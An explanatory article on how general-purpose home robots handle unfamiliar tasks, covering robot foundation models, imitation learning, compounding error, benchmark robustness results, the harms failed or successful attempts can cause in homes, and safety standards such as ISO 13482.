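# Unfamiliar tasks for home robots: when users supervise, teach or decline

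## What is an unfamiliar task for a home robot?

A general-purpose home robot does many kinds of household chores and takes instructions in ordinary language. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, use the example of asking a robot to put a vase away on a shelf to lay out its owner's options. An owner who knows that the robot almost always succeeds at this task can leave it alone with the vase. One who knows that it often fails may prefer to supervise, which means watching the robot and standing ready to intervene, for example by staying close enough to catch the vase, or to teach it first by demonstration, correction or instruction. The owner may also decline to have the robot attempt the task at all.

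Deciding whether to supervise, teach or decline is fairly easy when a robot has done a chore many times in the same kitchen. It is much harder when the task is unfamiliar, which means that nobody has trained or tested the robot on it. The object, the home, the instruction or the skill may be new. Sheidlower and colleagues think owners will inevitably ask for such tasks, because the promise of these robots is that people can request nearly anything. Researchers in human-robot interaction have begun to study what owners know when they make such a request and what they do next.

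Owners of a robot vacuum seldom have to wonder whether it can do a task, even if it understands free-form speech. Since August 2026, owners of the Matic, a robot that vacuums and mops, have been able to talk to it in whole sentences, which Google's Gemini model interprets on cloud servers. *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now* (Davis, 2026) gives the example of telling it to vacuum the dining room rug and then mop the bedroom floor. Owners can word a request however they like, but the task is always to clean a floor. The Matic has no arms, so they know it can't shelve a vase. A robot with two arms and a pair of grippers has the hardware for thousands of chores, and its owner can't tell by looking at it which of them its software can manage.

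### How the robot turns a request into movement

That software is usually a robot foundation model, a single model trained on data from many tasks so that a robot can attempt a wide range of physical tasks on request. It replaces the separate programs that engineers used to write or train for each chore.

The data come largely from demonstrations. A person either controls the robot's arms remotely, which is called teleoperation, or does the chore by hand while sensors record the motion. Sunday Robotics, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses the second method for its wheeled home robot, Memo. Volunteers do everyday housework wearing a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). The glove has nearly the same structure and sensor layout as Memo's hand, so a person's grip translates closely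 to the robot's.

Such recordings pair the camera images from each instant with the movement the person made next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, over a very large set of these pairs, until the movement it computes from an image is close to the one the person made. Roboticists call this imitation learning. Sunday adds a second stage in which robots practise on a test platform and correct their own errors. Sheidlower and colleagues note that more varied data and larger models tend to give better results on new tasks. But the finished model contains no list of the chores it can do, so even its makers have to test it to find out.

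The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action (VLA) policy. In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does. RT-2 and OpenVLA are two well-known VLA policies. They take the current camera image and an instruction such as "put the vase on the shelf", and output a small movement, usually of the gripper. For the gripper, the output specifies how far to shift it, how to turn it, and whether to open or close it. The robot carries out that movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats, typically several times a second, until the task ends. Some policies accept a picture of the desired result instead of words.

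A plain VLA policy computes some movement for whatever sentence and image it receives. Nothing in the cycle checks whether the request resembles anything in the training data, so the arm may move towards the vase as promptly as it would towards an object it has handled many times.

### The task success rate

Engineers mostly summarise a robot's reliability with its task success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A robot that shelves the vase in 4 of 5 attempts has a task success rate of 80%. With so few attempts, this figure is only a rough estimate of the chance that the next attempt will work, although people often read it as that chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%, so five attempts can't reliably distinguish an excellent robot from a poor one that got lucky.

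The success rate also depends on the test conditions. Most evaluations of robot foundation models use a stand-alone arm and short tasks in which it picks up one object and puts it somewhere else. Sheidlower and colleagues collected 16 tasks from three published evaluations, including moving an eggplant from a sink to a pot, closing an oven door and stacking cups. The success rates averaged about 66%, with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. A robot may well have a different success rate with another oven door that has a stiffer hinge.

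An unfamiliar task has no task success rate of its own, because nobody has counted any attempts at it. The owner must rely on either the robot's record on a similar task or an estimated success rate, which is the robot's own forecast for the task at hand. The two can differ widely. In an example from Sheidlower and colleagues, the robot is asked to move a green bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. Its estimated success rate was 1 in 5, but it had succeeded at a similar task 4 times in 5. In the similar task, the robot had grasped a can and then stopped before putting it in the refrigerator, while with the tea, the likely failure was picking up the wrong object. An owner who relied on the similar task would have expected four times the estimated success rate and watched for the wrong failure.

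### Four kinds of novelty

A request can be new to a robot because of the object, the home, the wording or the skill.

A task can be unfamiliar because the robot knows the chore but not the object. In an example from IT之家's account of Memo, a robot that has learned to fold only jeans may be unable to fold a scarf. The scarf has no waistband or legs, and the corners a robot might grasp are in different places, though a person who can fold jeans can fold a scarf without thinking about it.

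Even when a robot knows the chore and the object, a new home may differ from the surroundings it was trained in. For example, it may have put plates away in a test kitchen, but the cupboard in the new home has a sliding door and stands in shadow. Homes also change from day to day, so parts of a home can become unfamiliar even to a robot that has worked there for months. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, describes a flat with a cat asleep on the keyboard, a sock under the sofa and cups that someone moved to another cupboard the night before.

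The wording of a request can be new to a robot even when the objects and movements are familiar. Suppose the training data paired a movement with the words "put the cup in the sink", and the owner says "clear up after breakfast". The robot may do the wrong thing, or only part of the right one, even though the cup, the sink and the movement are the same.

A new skill is a movement, or a sequence of movements, that the training never covered. Popa (2026), in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*, points out that Isaac 1, a wheeled robot with claws from the start-up Weave Robotics, picks up dirty clothes, folds clean ones and puts them away, but does not load or run the washing machine. Most people would call all of these steps "doing the laundry". When Sunday published results for Memo's folding in December 2026, one commenter asked whether the robot could also iron, make beds and bring in the washing.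 Ironing involves much the same shirts as folding, but it also requires pressing a hot tool along the cloth at a steady speed, which folding practice does not teach.

If only the wording of a request is new to the robot, owners can rephrase it. Rephrasing won't help if the skill itself is new, and the realistic choices are then to teach the robot or to decline. Owners often cannot tell which of these situations they face.

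Owners never see the robot's training data, and a single chore can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. A robot asked to put away a vase may never have handled a tall glass object or reached a shelf that high. The request may not specify which shelf "away" means, and the robot may not know how to lower something top-heavy onto a narrow ledge. The owner sees this as one small chore, and if the vase ends up on the floor, they can't tell from the breakage which of the four problems caused it.

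Human intuition about task similarity is also unreliable, and specialists have no reliable measure to replace it. Sheidlower and colleagues needed to match each of their 16 tasks with the most similar other task. They tried comparing the task descriptions numerically and asking large language models, but neither method was as consistent as human judgement. Three members of the laboratory therefore labelled the pairs independently, using the task descriptions and videos of the robot succeeding and failing, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. An owner at home has no such videos and no other labellers to consult.

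A robot's conversation can also mislead its owner about what it can do. NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, uses a built-in large language model to talk and a separate model, Redwood AI, to do chores, according to the company's order page, *NEO*. A robot built this way could discuss the vase fluently, including the best place for it, but its owner wouldn't learn from this whether the robot could handle it.

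### Home robots on sale in late 2026

Few households have faced the choice yet. A handful of companies take orders for robots of this kind or test them in homes, and they promise quite different amounts of autonomy.

1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 for early buyers or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the announcement, promised that the robot would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day, with remote 1X staff guiding it through chores it does not know. The order page describes these first-day abilities more modestly as "basic autonomy". In a January 2026 press release, 1X (2026) announced a new model, built on video data, that lets NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", even with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The order page is the better guide to what an owner should expect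 because it provides for "complex tasks NEO doesn’t know", whereas a buyer who read only the press release would conclude that no task is unfamiliar to NEO.

Accounts of whether NEO has reached customers conflict. The headline of Компьютерра's October 2026 article was about humanoids finally arriving in people's flats, but the article describes a robot with a price and an order page, and demonstrations that a human operator carried out by teleoperation. 1X sold its first year's production within five days of the launch, Oitzman reports in The Robot Report, but the first robots from its Californian factory went to internal testing and the company's own home trials, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, wrote in 1X's *NEO Factory* that more employees needed NEOs at home and that work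 would continue until the product was ready for a general audience. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and cited Børnich's promise of robots in homes before the end of the year. Most likely, at the start of November people could order a NEO and 1X staff were trying it out, but the company had not yet made its promised deliveries to paying customers.

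The hardware may be further along than the software. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) says NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but judges that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has trouble with both. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that problems with the hands, durability and AI led the company to move its target for customer deliveries to late 2027.

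Weave's Isaac 1 is less ambitious and less expensive, at $7,999 or $449 a month. The company began taking preorders in July 2026, as PYMNTS reported in *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026), and planned the first shipments for autumn. Popa describes a robot that does a short list of chores mostly on its own, with a human operator who can take over the tricky ones. According to a second article from IT之家, *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026), Isaac 1 folds simple items such as shirts and shorts by itself, while a remote operator folds trousers, a division few owners would guess.

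Memo has the fullest record from real homes. In autumn 2026, Sunday placed the robot with 20 households from the waiting list for its test programme. Memo had never entered these homes, and Sunday gave it no extra training for them. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo did 121 folding jobs over several weeks and handled 1,860 garments. It worked without remote human operation for 99.8% of its working time, and its hardware never broke down. The 99.8% is not a task success rate, because it also counts any time Memo spent folding badly. In July, Sunday published a success rate of over 99% from earlier folding tests in unfamiliar homes, which included garments it had not specifically trained the robot on.

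This is strong evidence that one robot can cope with new homes and new objects. But all 121 jobs used the same skill, the one Sunday had trained and tested most thoroughly. Given these figures, an owner could reasonably leave Memo alone with a basket of washing, but would still have little idea how it would handle a vase.

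## Why do robots fail more often on tasks they were not trained on?

Memo's success with laundry doesn't reliably predict how it will do with a vase, because robots of this kind learn by imitation. Imitation learning fits a policy to recorded situations and doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in others. A policy may still do well in a new situation, and this has become more common lately, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

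### Learning by imitation

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a VLA policy, in this case one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Training starts with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can recognise a plate before it is trained on any robot data. The model then learns from demonstrations to imitate movements, in short sequences called action chunks.

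At each recorded moment, the policy gives a probability to every chunk it might produce, and training makes the recorded chunk more probable. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the whole dataset, where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability of the recorded chunk a given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. The observation combines the camera images with the robot's joint positions.

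That average covers only the moments in the dataset. If the demonstrations show cups at many points across the middle of a table, training shapes the policy's movements at those points, and usually in the gaps between them too. A cup at the table's edge isn't part of the average, so the policy's movement towards it could be right or badly wrong without affecting the training score. Every unfamiliar task involves a distribution shift like this, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use.

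### How small errors compound

A robot can also cause a distribution shift itself, even during a chore it has practised. Suppose its gripper closes slightly too high on the vase and the vase begins to tilt. The training data contain few tilting vases because the people who recorded the demonstrations held theirs properly. The policy is now working from an image unlike those it learned from, so its next movement is more likely to be wrong than the first was. The vase tilts further, and the next image is even less like the training data. Roboticists call this process compounding error.

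In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic bound on how a robot's mistakes accumulate. Suppose a chore takes T decisions, and the policy errs with probability ε at each one while it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number would be εT. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the robot out of the demonstrated situations for good, and it errs at every later decision. A first mistake at decision 1 leads to T errors in total, one at decision 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. Each of these first mistakes has a probability of at most ε, so the expected total is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the task's length.

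With ε at 5%, ten decisions would produce half an error on average if errors had no after-effects, and about 2.4 in the worst case, where the robot never recovers from a mistake. For twenty decisions, the figures are 1 and 7.8. Real chores involve far more decisions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5, a policy that computes a new chunk after 15 or 25 small steps. Most of its robots take 50 steps a second, so a two-minute chore needs at least 240 decisions at that rate. Robots can finish such chores because their error rate per decision is much lower than 5% and because they can often correct a mistake when the next image arrives.

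A household chore can be divided into steps, such as opening the cupboard or taking out a plate. If a robot completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it finishes the whole chore about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If an unfamiliar kitchen lowered the rate for each step to 85%, the robot would finish the chore only about 20% of the time, though an owner watching one step might not notice the difference. Real steps aren't independent. A plate left crooked makes the next one harder to stack, which lowers the true figure, while a robot that can retry a failed grasp will do better than this calculation suggests.

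Robots seem to complete parts of tasks much more often than whole ones. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test of four general-purpose policies, gives partial credit for progress through each tabletop task. Even in familiar conditions, the DreamZero policy had a progress score of 34 but completed fewer than 5% of the tasks. All four policies did worse in unfamiliar conditions. The task success rate of the X2Real team's own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3%, while its progress score fell less steeply, from 67 to 57.

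One remedy is to include mistakes in the training data. Ai and colleagues add failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and moments when a person corrected the robot. They label the recordings for speed, quality and mistakes, because a policy trained on an unlabelled mixture tends to average good and bad movements. When the robot is in use, they ask it for top quality and no mistakes. A version trained without recordings of earlier robots' own attempts did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry.

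### Measured drops, one change at a time

To find out which differences matter most, researchers change one thing about a task and keep the rest the same. Much of this work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that has become the standard test for VLA policies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies, several of them variants of OpenVLA, under seven kinds of change. Before any change, the ten policies' success rates ranged from 76.5% to 97.6%. The averages here give each policy equal weight.

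| What changed | Average drop in success (percentage points) | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Starting pose of the robot's arm | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise, such as blur | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Layout of the objects | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background and surface textures | 23 | 3 to 65 |

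The two most damaging changes are to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position. A person putting away a plate would barely notice standing a step further to the left or starting with their arm in a different position. A second camera on the robot's wrist makes some difference. After changes to the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, still succeeded 59.7% of the time, while a version without it succeeded 16.8% of the time.

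A new home usually differs from the training conditions in several ways at once. Fei and colleagues also tested one policy on pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials of each pair, and found that two changes together reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, phrasing, the starting states of robot and objects, and table height among the factors that vary. A manufacturer cannot test every combination, because trials on a physical robot are slow and ten settings for each of five such factors would give 100,000 combinations.

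The drop from layout changes comes mostly from moving the target object. When Fei and colleagues added clutter to the scene, five of the policies did only slightly worse, but success fell sharply when they moved the object the robot was supposed to pick up. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, each run 50 times per task. All three scored above 90% on the standard test, but OpenVLA and π0 almost always failed once the object had moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 kept working only up to about 0.4. The arm often reached for where the object had been during training.

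A robot can seem to cope with a changed object when it is actually ignoring the change. Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and asked for the salad dressing, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on empty air. Training on more varied objects seems to help. Physical Intelligence reports that in rooms π0.5 had never been in, with new examples of familiar kinds of object, it went for the requested item 86% of the time and put it in the right place 83% of the time. Black and colleagues found that performance improved more slowly for kinds of object that were missing from the training data.

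### Following the scene instead of the words

New wording caused a relatively mild drop of 25 points, but Fei and colleagues suspected that some policies were coping with reworded instructions by ignoring them. To test this, they left the instruction blank. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. On long tasks, where the words seem to matter more, it did much worse without one. They then kept the scene the same but asked for tomato sauce where the training had always asked for alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the arm usually went for the soup.

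In shortcut learning, a policy relies on a cue that happened to predict the right movement during training instead of the cue that should determine it. For example, if a certain arrangement of groceries always came with a request for soup, the policy can predict the movement from the image alone. Using the words of the request would not raise its training score, so training does little to make the policy use them.

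*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites two results that support this explanation. In the first, researchers changed the object named in the instruction on LIBERO tasks where the scene alone is enough to identify the task. Four recent policies, including π0.5, still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. The second result comes from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten tasks set in the same kitchen with the same objects. There, a policy can't tell from the scene which task the person wants, and OpenVLA-OFT carried out the newly requested task in 97% of episodes. So policies of this kind can learn to follow instructions when the training data make the words necessary.

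The standard LIBERO test can't detect the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues point out that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A policy can therefore score above 90% whether it understands the request or has memorised one movement per scene. Changing what the instruction asks for distinguishes the two kinds of policy, but rewording the same request doesn't, because a policy that ignores the words will ignore the new ones too.

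Newer policies are better at following instructions that contradict the habits in their training data. In Ai and colleagues' recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. In a second test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data only showed the reverse. Success in this test depended on a separate model that drew a picture of the next state the robot should reach.

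A policy that does respond to words can still be sensitive to how a task is worded. In an early experiment with an air fryer, π0.7's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of work on how to explain the task, according to one researcher's account in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. Owners may therefore get better results by rephrasing, but an owner who tried only the first wording would have concluded that the robot couldn't use an air fryer.

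### New skills

A robot can fail even when a task only combines two skills it has already learned. Zhou and colleagues' robot succeeded when asked separately to put a bowl on a stove and to turn on the stove, but it failed every time they asked for both in one instruction. The policy had learned each movement, but it had no training example of going from the end of one to the start of the other.

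The best evidence of progress on new skills comes from π0.7. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% on tasks that were unseen or new to that particular robot. The unseen tasks included scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. The robot could not cook a sweet potato from a single request. That task has several stages and takes up to five minutes. The robot could do unfamiliar kitchen tasks of that kind when a person talked it through each step.

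These figures may slightly overstate how well the robot handles new tasks. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that it may contain related movements. But their comparison with people makes the remaining gap look smaller. They asked ten expert operators to fold shirts by remotely controlling a type of robot that none of them had used to fold a shirt before. The operators succeeded in 80.6% of their attempts. π0.7, which had no folding data from that type of robot, succeeded in 80%.

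Robots do much worse on tasks that require practical common sense. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five general-purpose policies, including π0.5 but not π0.7, without training them on the tasks. No policy had a success rate above 30% on any task, and success was close to zero on tasks that depended on judging what the space around an object allows. The policies had different designs but tended to fail on the same tasks and in the same ways, so an owner could not expect to avoid these failures by choosing another brand.

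### Results in unseen homes

The LIBERO results come from simulation, and mostly from policies whose final training used a narrow set of demonstrations. They show how brittle a policy can be after such training, but they don't establish how a robot with broader training will do in a real kitchen. For example, π0.5 succeeded only 38% of the time on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks after the objects had moved. Yet when Black and colleagues tested it in three real homes that weren't in its training data, it consistently put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. They ran ten trials of each task and scored the share of steps completed, which is more generous than a task success rate because a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50%.

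The variety of the data made the difference. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and each version processed the same amount of data. Versions trained on more locations generally did better in mock homes that none of them had trained in. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model that had trained in the test homes themselves, but it did significantly worse when the data from other robots and the web was left out of its training.

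Ai and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the same idea with π0.7. They trained one version without the 20% of their data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did significantly worse on short unseen tasks, though both had the same amount of training data.

Broader training data also help in simulation, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained an OpenVLA variant on more than 20,000 extra recordings, generated with the same tools as their test. Its overall success rate under the seven kinds of change rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different pose. Redesigning how the policy represents movement may help more with changed starting poses. A method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot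 currently sees, and it succeeded 66.0% of the time when the starting pose changed.

The largest of these tests in real homes took place in September 2026. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026).

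In Figure's comparison, prior training on the company's large dataset of human behaviour raised the success rate about sixfold, from 9% to 56%, with the same hardware and task data. The new model also needed half as much task data to match the success rate its predecessor had achieved in a single place where Figure had first collected data. The trial count is high enough to take the 56% seriously. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 61%, but it should be somewhat wider because each home accounts for about 14 trials and a difficult home could cause several failures.

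In those homes, the robot still left the chore unfinished more than four times in ten. Sunday's Memo succeeded over 99% of the time when folding in unfamiliar homes, but it was doing one kind of chore it had practised thoroughly, and the two companies ran different tests. Together, the results suggest that robots can now use a well-trained skill in a new home without much difficulty, but that few skills have been trained that well.

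Some of the remaining failures have little to do with the amount of data. Black and colleagues describe cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open, and cases where the robot's arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. π0.5 also had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. In other trials it could work the drawer but opened and closed it several times while putting things away.

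## What harm can a failed attempt do in a home?

A robot that repeatedly opens and closes the same drawer wastes a few minutes, but one that dithers like this while holding a pan of hot oil could put someone in hospital. A task success rate measures only how often a robot fails, and people also care about the harm a failure could do. When Sheidlower and colleagues let passers-by watch a robot arm putting soup cans on a shelf, one wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

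### A scale of harms

The mildest harm is wasted time, as when the robot stops with a can in its gripper and the owner has to put the can away. A mess takes more effort to fix, but only some food is lost. Sheidlower and colleagues gave their participants the example of a robot that knocks over a milk carton and can't pick it up. Broken objects are worse because they cost money and some can't be replaced. Glassware is an obvious example, and Vargas put it in the headline of an article on NEO's hands. A gripper will crush a wine glass if it squeezes too hard and drop it if it squeezes too gently.

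Damage to the home itself, such as a cracked tile or a scorched worktop, usually means paying for a repair. Fire and flood are more serious because they keep spreading after the robot has stopped moving. A tap running at 10 litres a minute into a blocked sink can put nearly 600 litres on the floor in an hour. Injury ranks highest, but this order is only approximate, since a bruise is less serious than a house fire.

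One harm can also lead to another. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) highlights combined hazards that endanger people indirectly, especially in public places. In a kitchen, someone might slip on the spilled milk. If the owner doesn't wipe it up promptly, it may also warp a wooden floor by evening.

Even a good robot will often make small mistakes. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out that a robot that made 10,000 movements a day and acted as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. A household could live with that only if nearly all the mistakes were as harmless as reopening a drawer. If one mistake in 1,000 broke something, the household would lose an object about every ten days.

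### Equal success rates, unequal failures

The appendix to Sheidlower and colleagues' study describes how the robot failed at 15 of its 16 tasks. It never failed at the other task, wiping a cutting board. The researchers wrote the descriptions from videos, recording what physically happened without guessing at causes. The last column of the table adds what could happen next in a working kitchen.

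| Task | Successes | How the robot failed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can of soup to the refrigerator | 4 of 5 | Grasped the can, then halted | Wasted time |
| Close the oven door | 4 of 5 | Missed the handle and left the door open | Wasted time, or a burn if the oven is hot |
| Lift the lid off a pan | 4 of 5 | Dropped the lid, which shook the pan | A clatter, or a splash if the pan is full |
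| Move a pot from the stove to the sink | 4 of 5 | Pushed the pot around the stove and towards the edge | A spill or a scald if the pot falls |
| Put a carrot on a plate | 4 of 10 | Failed to grasp the carrot or knocked over the plate | A broken plate |
| Move a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door | 1 of 5 | Went for a different object | Depends on the object |
| Push down a toaster lever | 1 of 5 | Failed to push the lever | Cold bread |

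Seven of the 16 tasks had a success rate of 80%, including the four at the top of the table. By that figure alone, the soup and the pot seem equally risky. The toaster task had one of the two lowest success rates in the study, but its failure was probably the most harmless. An owner who relied on success rates would supervise the robot when it used the toaster but not when it handled the pot.

Picking up the wrong object is hard to place on the scale because the harm depends on what else is within reach. The robot also made this mistake when asked to move a salt shaker, a task it completed in 9 of 12 attempts. The object it picks up instead of the salt could be a pepper mill or a knife.

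The appendix records only one failure for each of the seven tasks, because the robot succeeded in four out of five attempts at each. The pot moved towards the edge in its one failed attempt, but another failure might go better or worse. If the pot fell off in one out of three failures, there would be a two-in-three chance of not seeing it fall in a single failed attempt. Sheidlower and colleagues presented their failure cases to participants as the most likely ones, and they recommend that researchers also report the worst case.

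Even one simple task can go wrong in several ways. The arm shelving soup cans sometimes hovered over a can without grasping it. On other attempts it pushed the can into the shelf or dropped it on the table.

### When the robot succeeds and still does harm

One task in the appendix was to move a banana from the sink to the stove, and the robot succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts. The appendix doesn't mention whether the hob was on. If it was hot, each success would have burnt the banana and the failure would have left it safely in the sink, so a more capable robot would do more damage. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' simulated robot failed when asked to put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on. Success would have left the bowl on a lit stove, which is fine for a steel bowl but a fire risk for a plastic one.

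*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that for a kitchen robot "task success alone does not establish safety". It describes a method from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, that examines each command a machine can receive or issue and looks for ways it could cause harm. A command can be missing, as when the robot cooks an egg and never turns off the gas. It can be unsafe in the circumstances, such as putting a tea towel on a hob that is still hot. It can come at the wrong moment, so that the gripper opens before the glass is over the shelf, or last too long, so that the robot keeps pouring after the cup is full. Only some of these errors would lower a task success rate, since a robot that leaves the gas on has still cooked the egg.

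*Physical AI* acknowledges that the method can't guarantee the analysts have thought of everything. If a machine has a fixed list of jobs, they can at least work through every command, but a robot that accepts any request has no such list.

A vague request makes a robot more likely to complete a task in an unsafe way. Rachman and colleagues open their article with an imagined care-home resident asking a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, tap water at 60°C can severely burn an adult's skin in about six seconds, while at 49°C this takes about five minutes. A robot could fill the bath to the right depth and still scald the person who gets in. Even a robot that refuses requests it recognises as hazardous might accept this one, because nothing in the wording suggests danger.

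### No fence and no trained operator

Factories have used strong, fast robots for decades, mostly by keeping people away from them. *Robotics*, a working draft on robot safety from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots, by contrast, may work around people of "any age or ability". A factory robot often has a fence around it, and opening the gate stops the robot. The people who go through the gate are trained, and the parts inside are where the robot is programmed to find them.

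A home may have a toddler who wants to hold the robot's hand, a cat asleep on the worktop and a visitor who has never seen the robot before, as well as kettles, knives and stairs. People may also not notice that the robot is behind them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) identifies this as one of the hazards that safety standards for home robots already recognise.

Sensors that work well in a warehouse may not have been tested on the smallest members of a household. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* explains that the test pieces for driverless industrial trucks include two cylinders, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down. A crawling baby is not much like either. Robotic lawn mowers have shown a problem with small bodies. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. Some models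 injured the carcasses, and nearly all the models had to touch a hedgehog to detect it.

A home robot is usually run by its owner, who has a manual instead of an operator's training. A consumer leaflet on personal care robots from BSI, the British standards body, advises manufacturers to supply a detailed manual and clear warnings, for example about maximum weights. Those measures suit a robot with known jobs. A manual can give the heaviest load the arm can lift, but its writers can't anticipate every object an owner will ask the robot to carry, or whether a dog will be asleep beneath it.

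### Mass, force and falls

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* ranks mechanical hazards among the most prominent in robots, ahead of electrical and thermal ones. The energy of a moving part is half its mass times the square of its speed. If a robot's arm behaves like a 3 kg object moving at 1 metre per second, it carries 1.5 joules, and at twice that speed it carries 6 joules.

A robot with a gentle arm can still hit someone hard if it falls. If a robot of NEO's weight, about 30 kg, toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 70 cm, the fall would release about 200 joules, more than 130 times the energy of the slow arm. Injury also depends on the contact area, because padding spreads the force and a knife in the gripper concentrates it.

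A robot arm can injure someone by pinching them even when it moves slowly. A finger caught in a closing joint can't move away, as a person bumped in open space can, and the force continues until the robot lets go. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits a sustained squeeze on the hand or fingers to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. That limit applies to adult workers, so it doesn't establish what is safe for a two-year-old.

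Stopping a robot doesn't always remove the danger. An arm bolted to a bench becomes fairly safe when someone cuts its power, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall. ISO is developing a separate standard for robots that balance actively, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous machines. Wheeled robots such as Memo and Isaac 1 avoid some of this risk, though any tall robot can tip while holding something heavy at arm's length. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, including collision avoidance, joints that give way on contact and control systems that cope with hardware faults and falls.

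### What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for home robots. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers "personal care robots", including mobile servant robots, the natural category for a machine like Memo or NEO. Manufacturers must identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it to an acceptable level. The hazards include batteries, sharp or awkward shapes, robot motion, moving parts and navigation errors. Other clauses cover stopping, speed, force, stability and limits on where the robot may go.

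ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft of the second edition, follows the same sequence of measures for most hazards. If the robot's elbow could trap a finger, for example, the designers should first try to reshape the joint so that a finger doesn't fit. If some risk remains, they can add a cover or a sensor, then warn users about whatever danger is left, and finally check that the measures work. They decide how reliable a safety function must be by considering how severe and how probable the harm would be and whether a person could avoid it. A baby on a play mat, for instance, can't move away from a swinging arm as an adult can.

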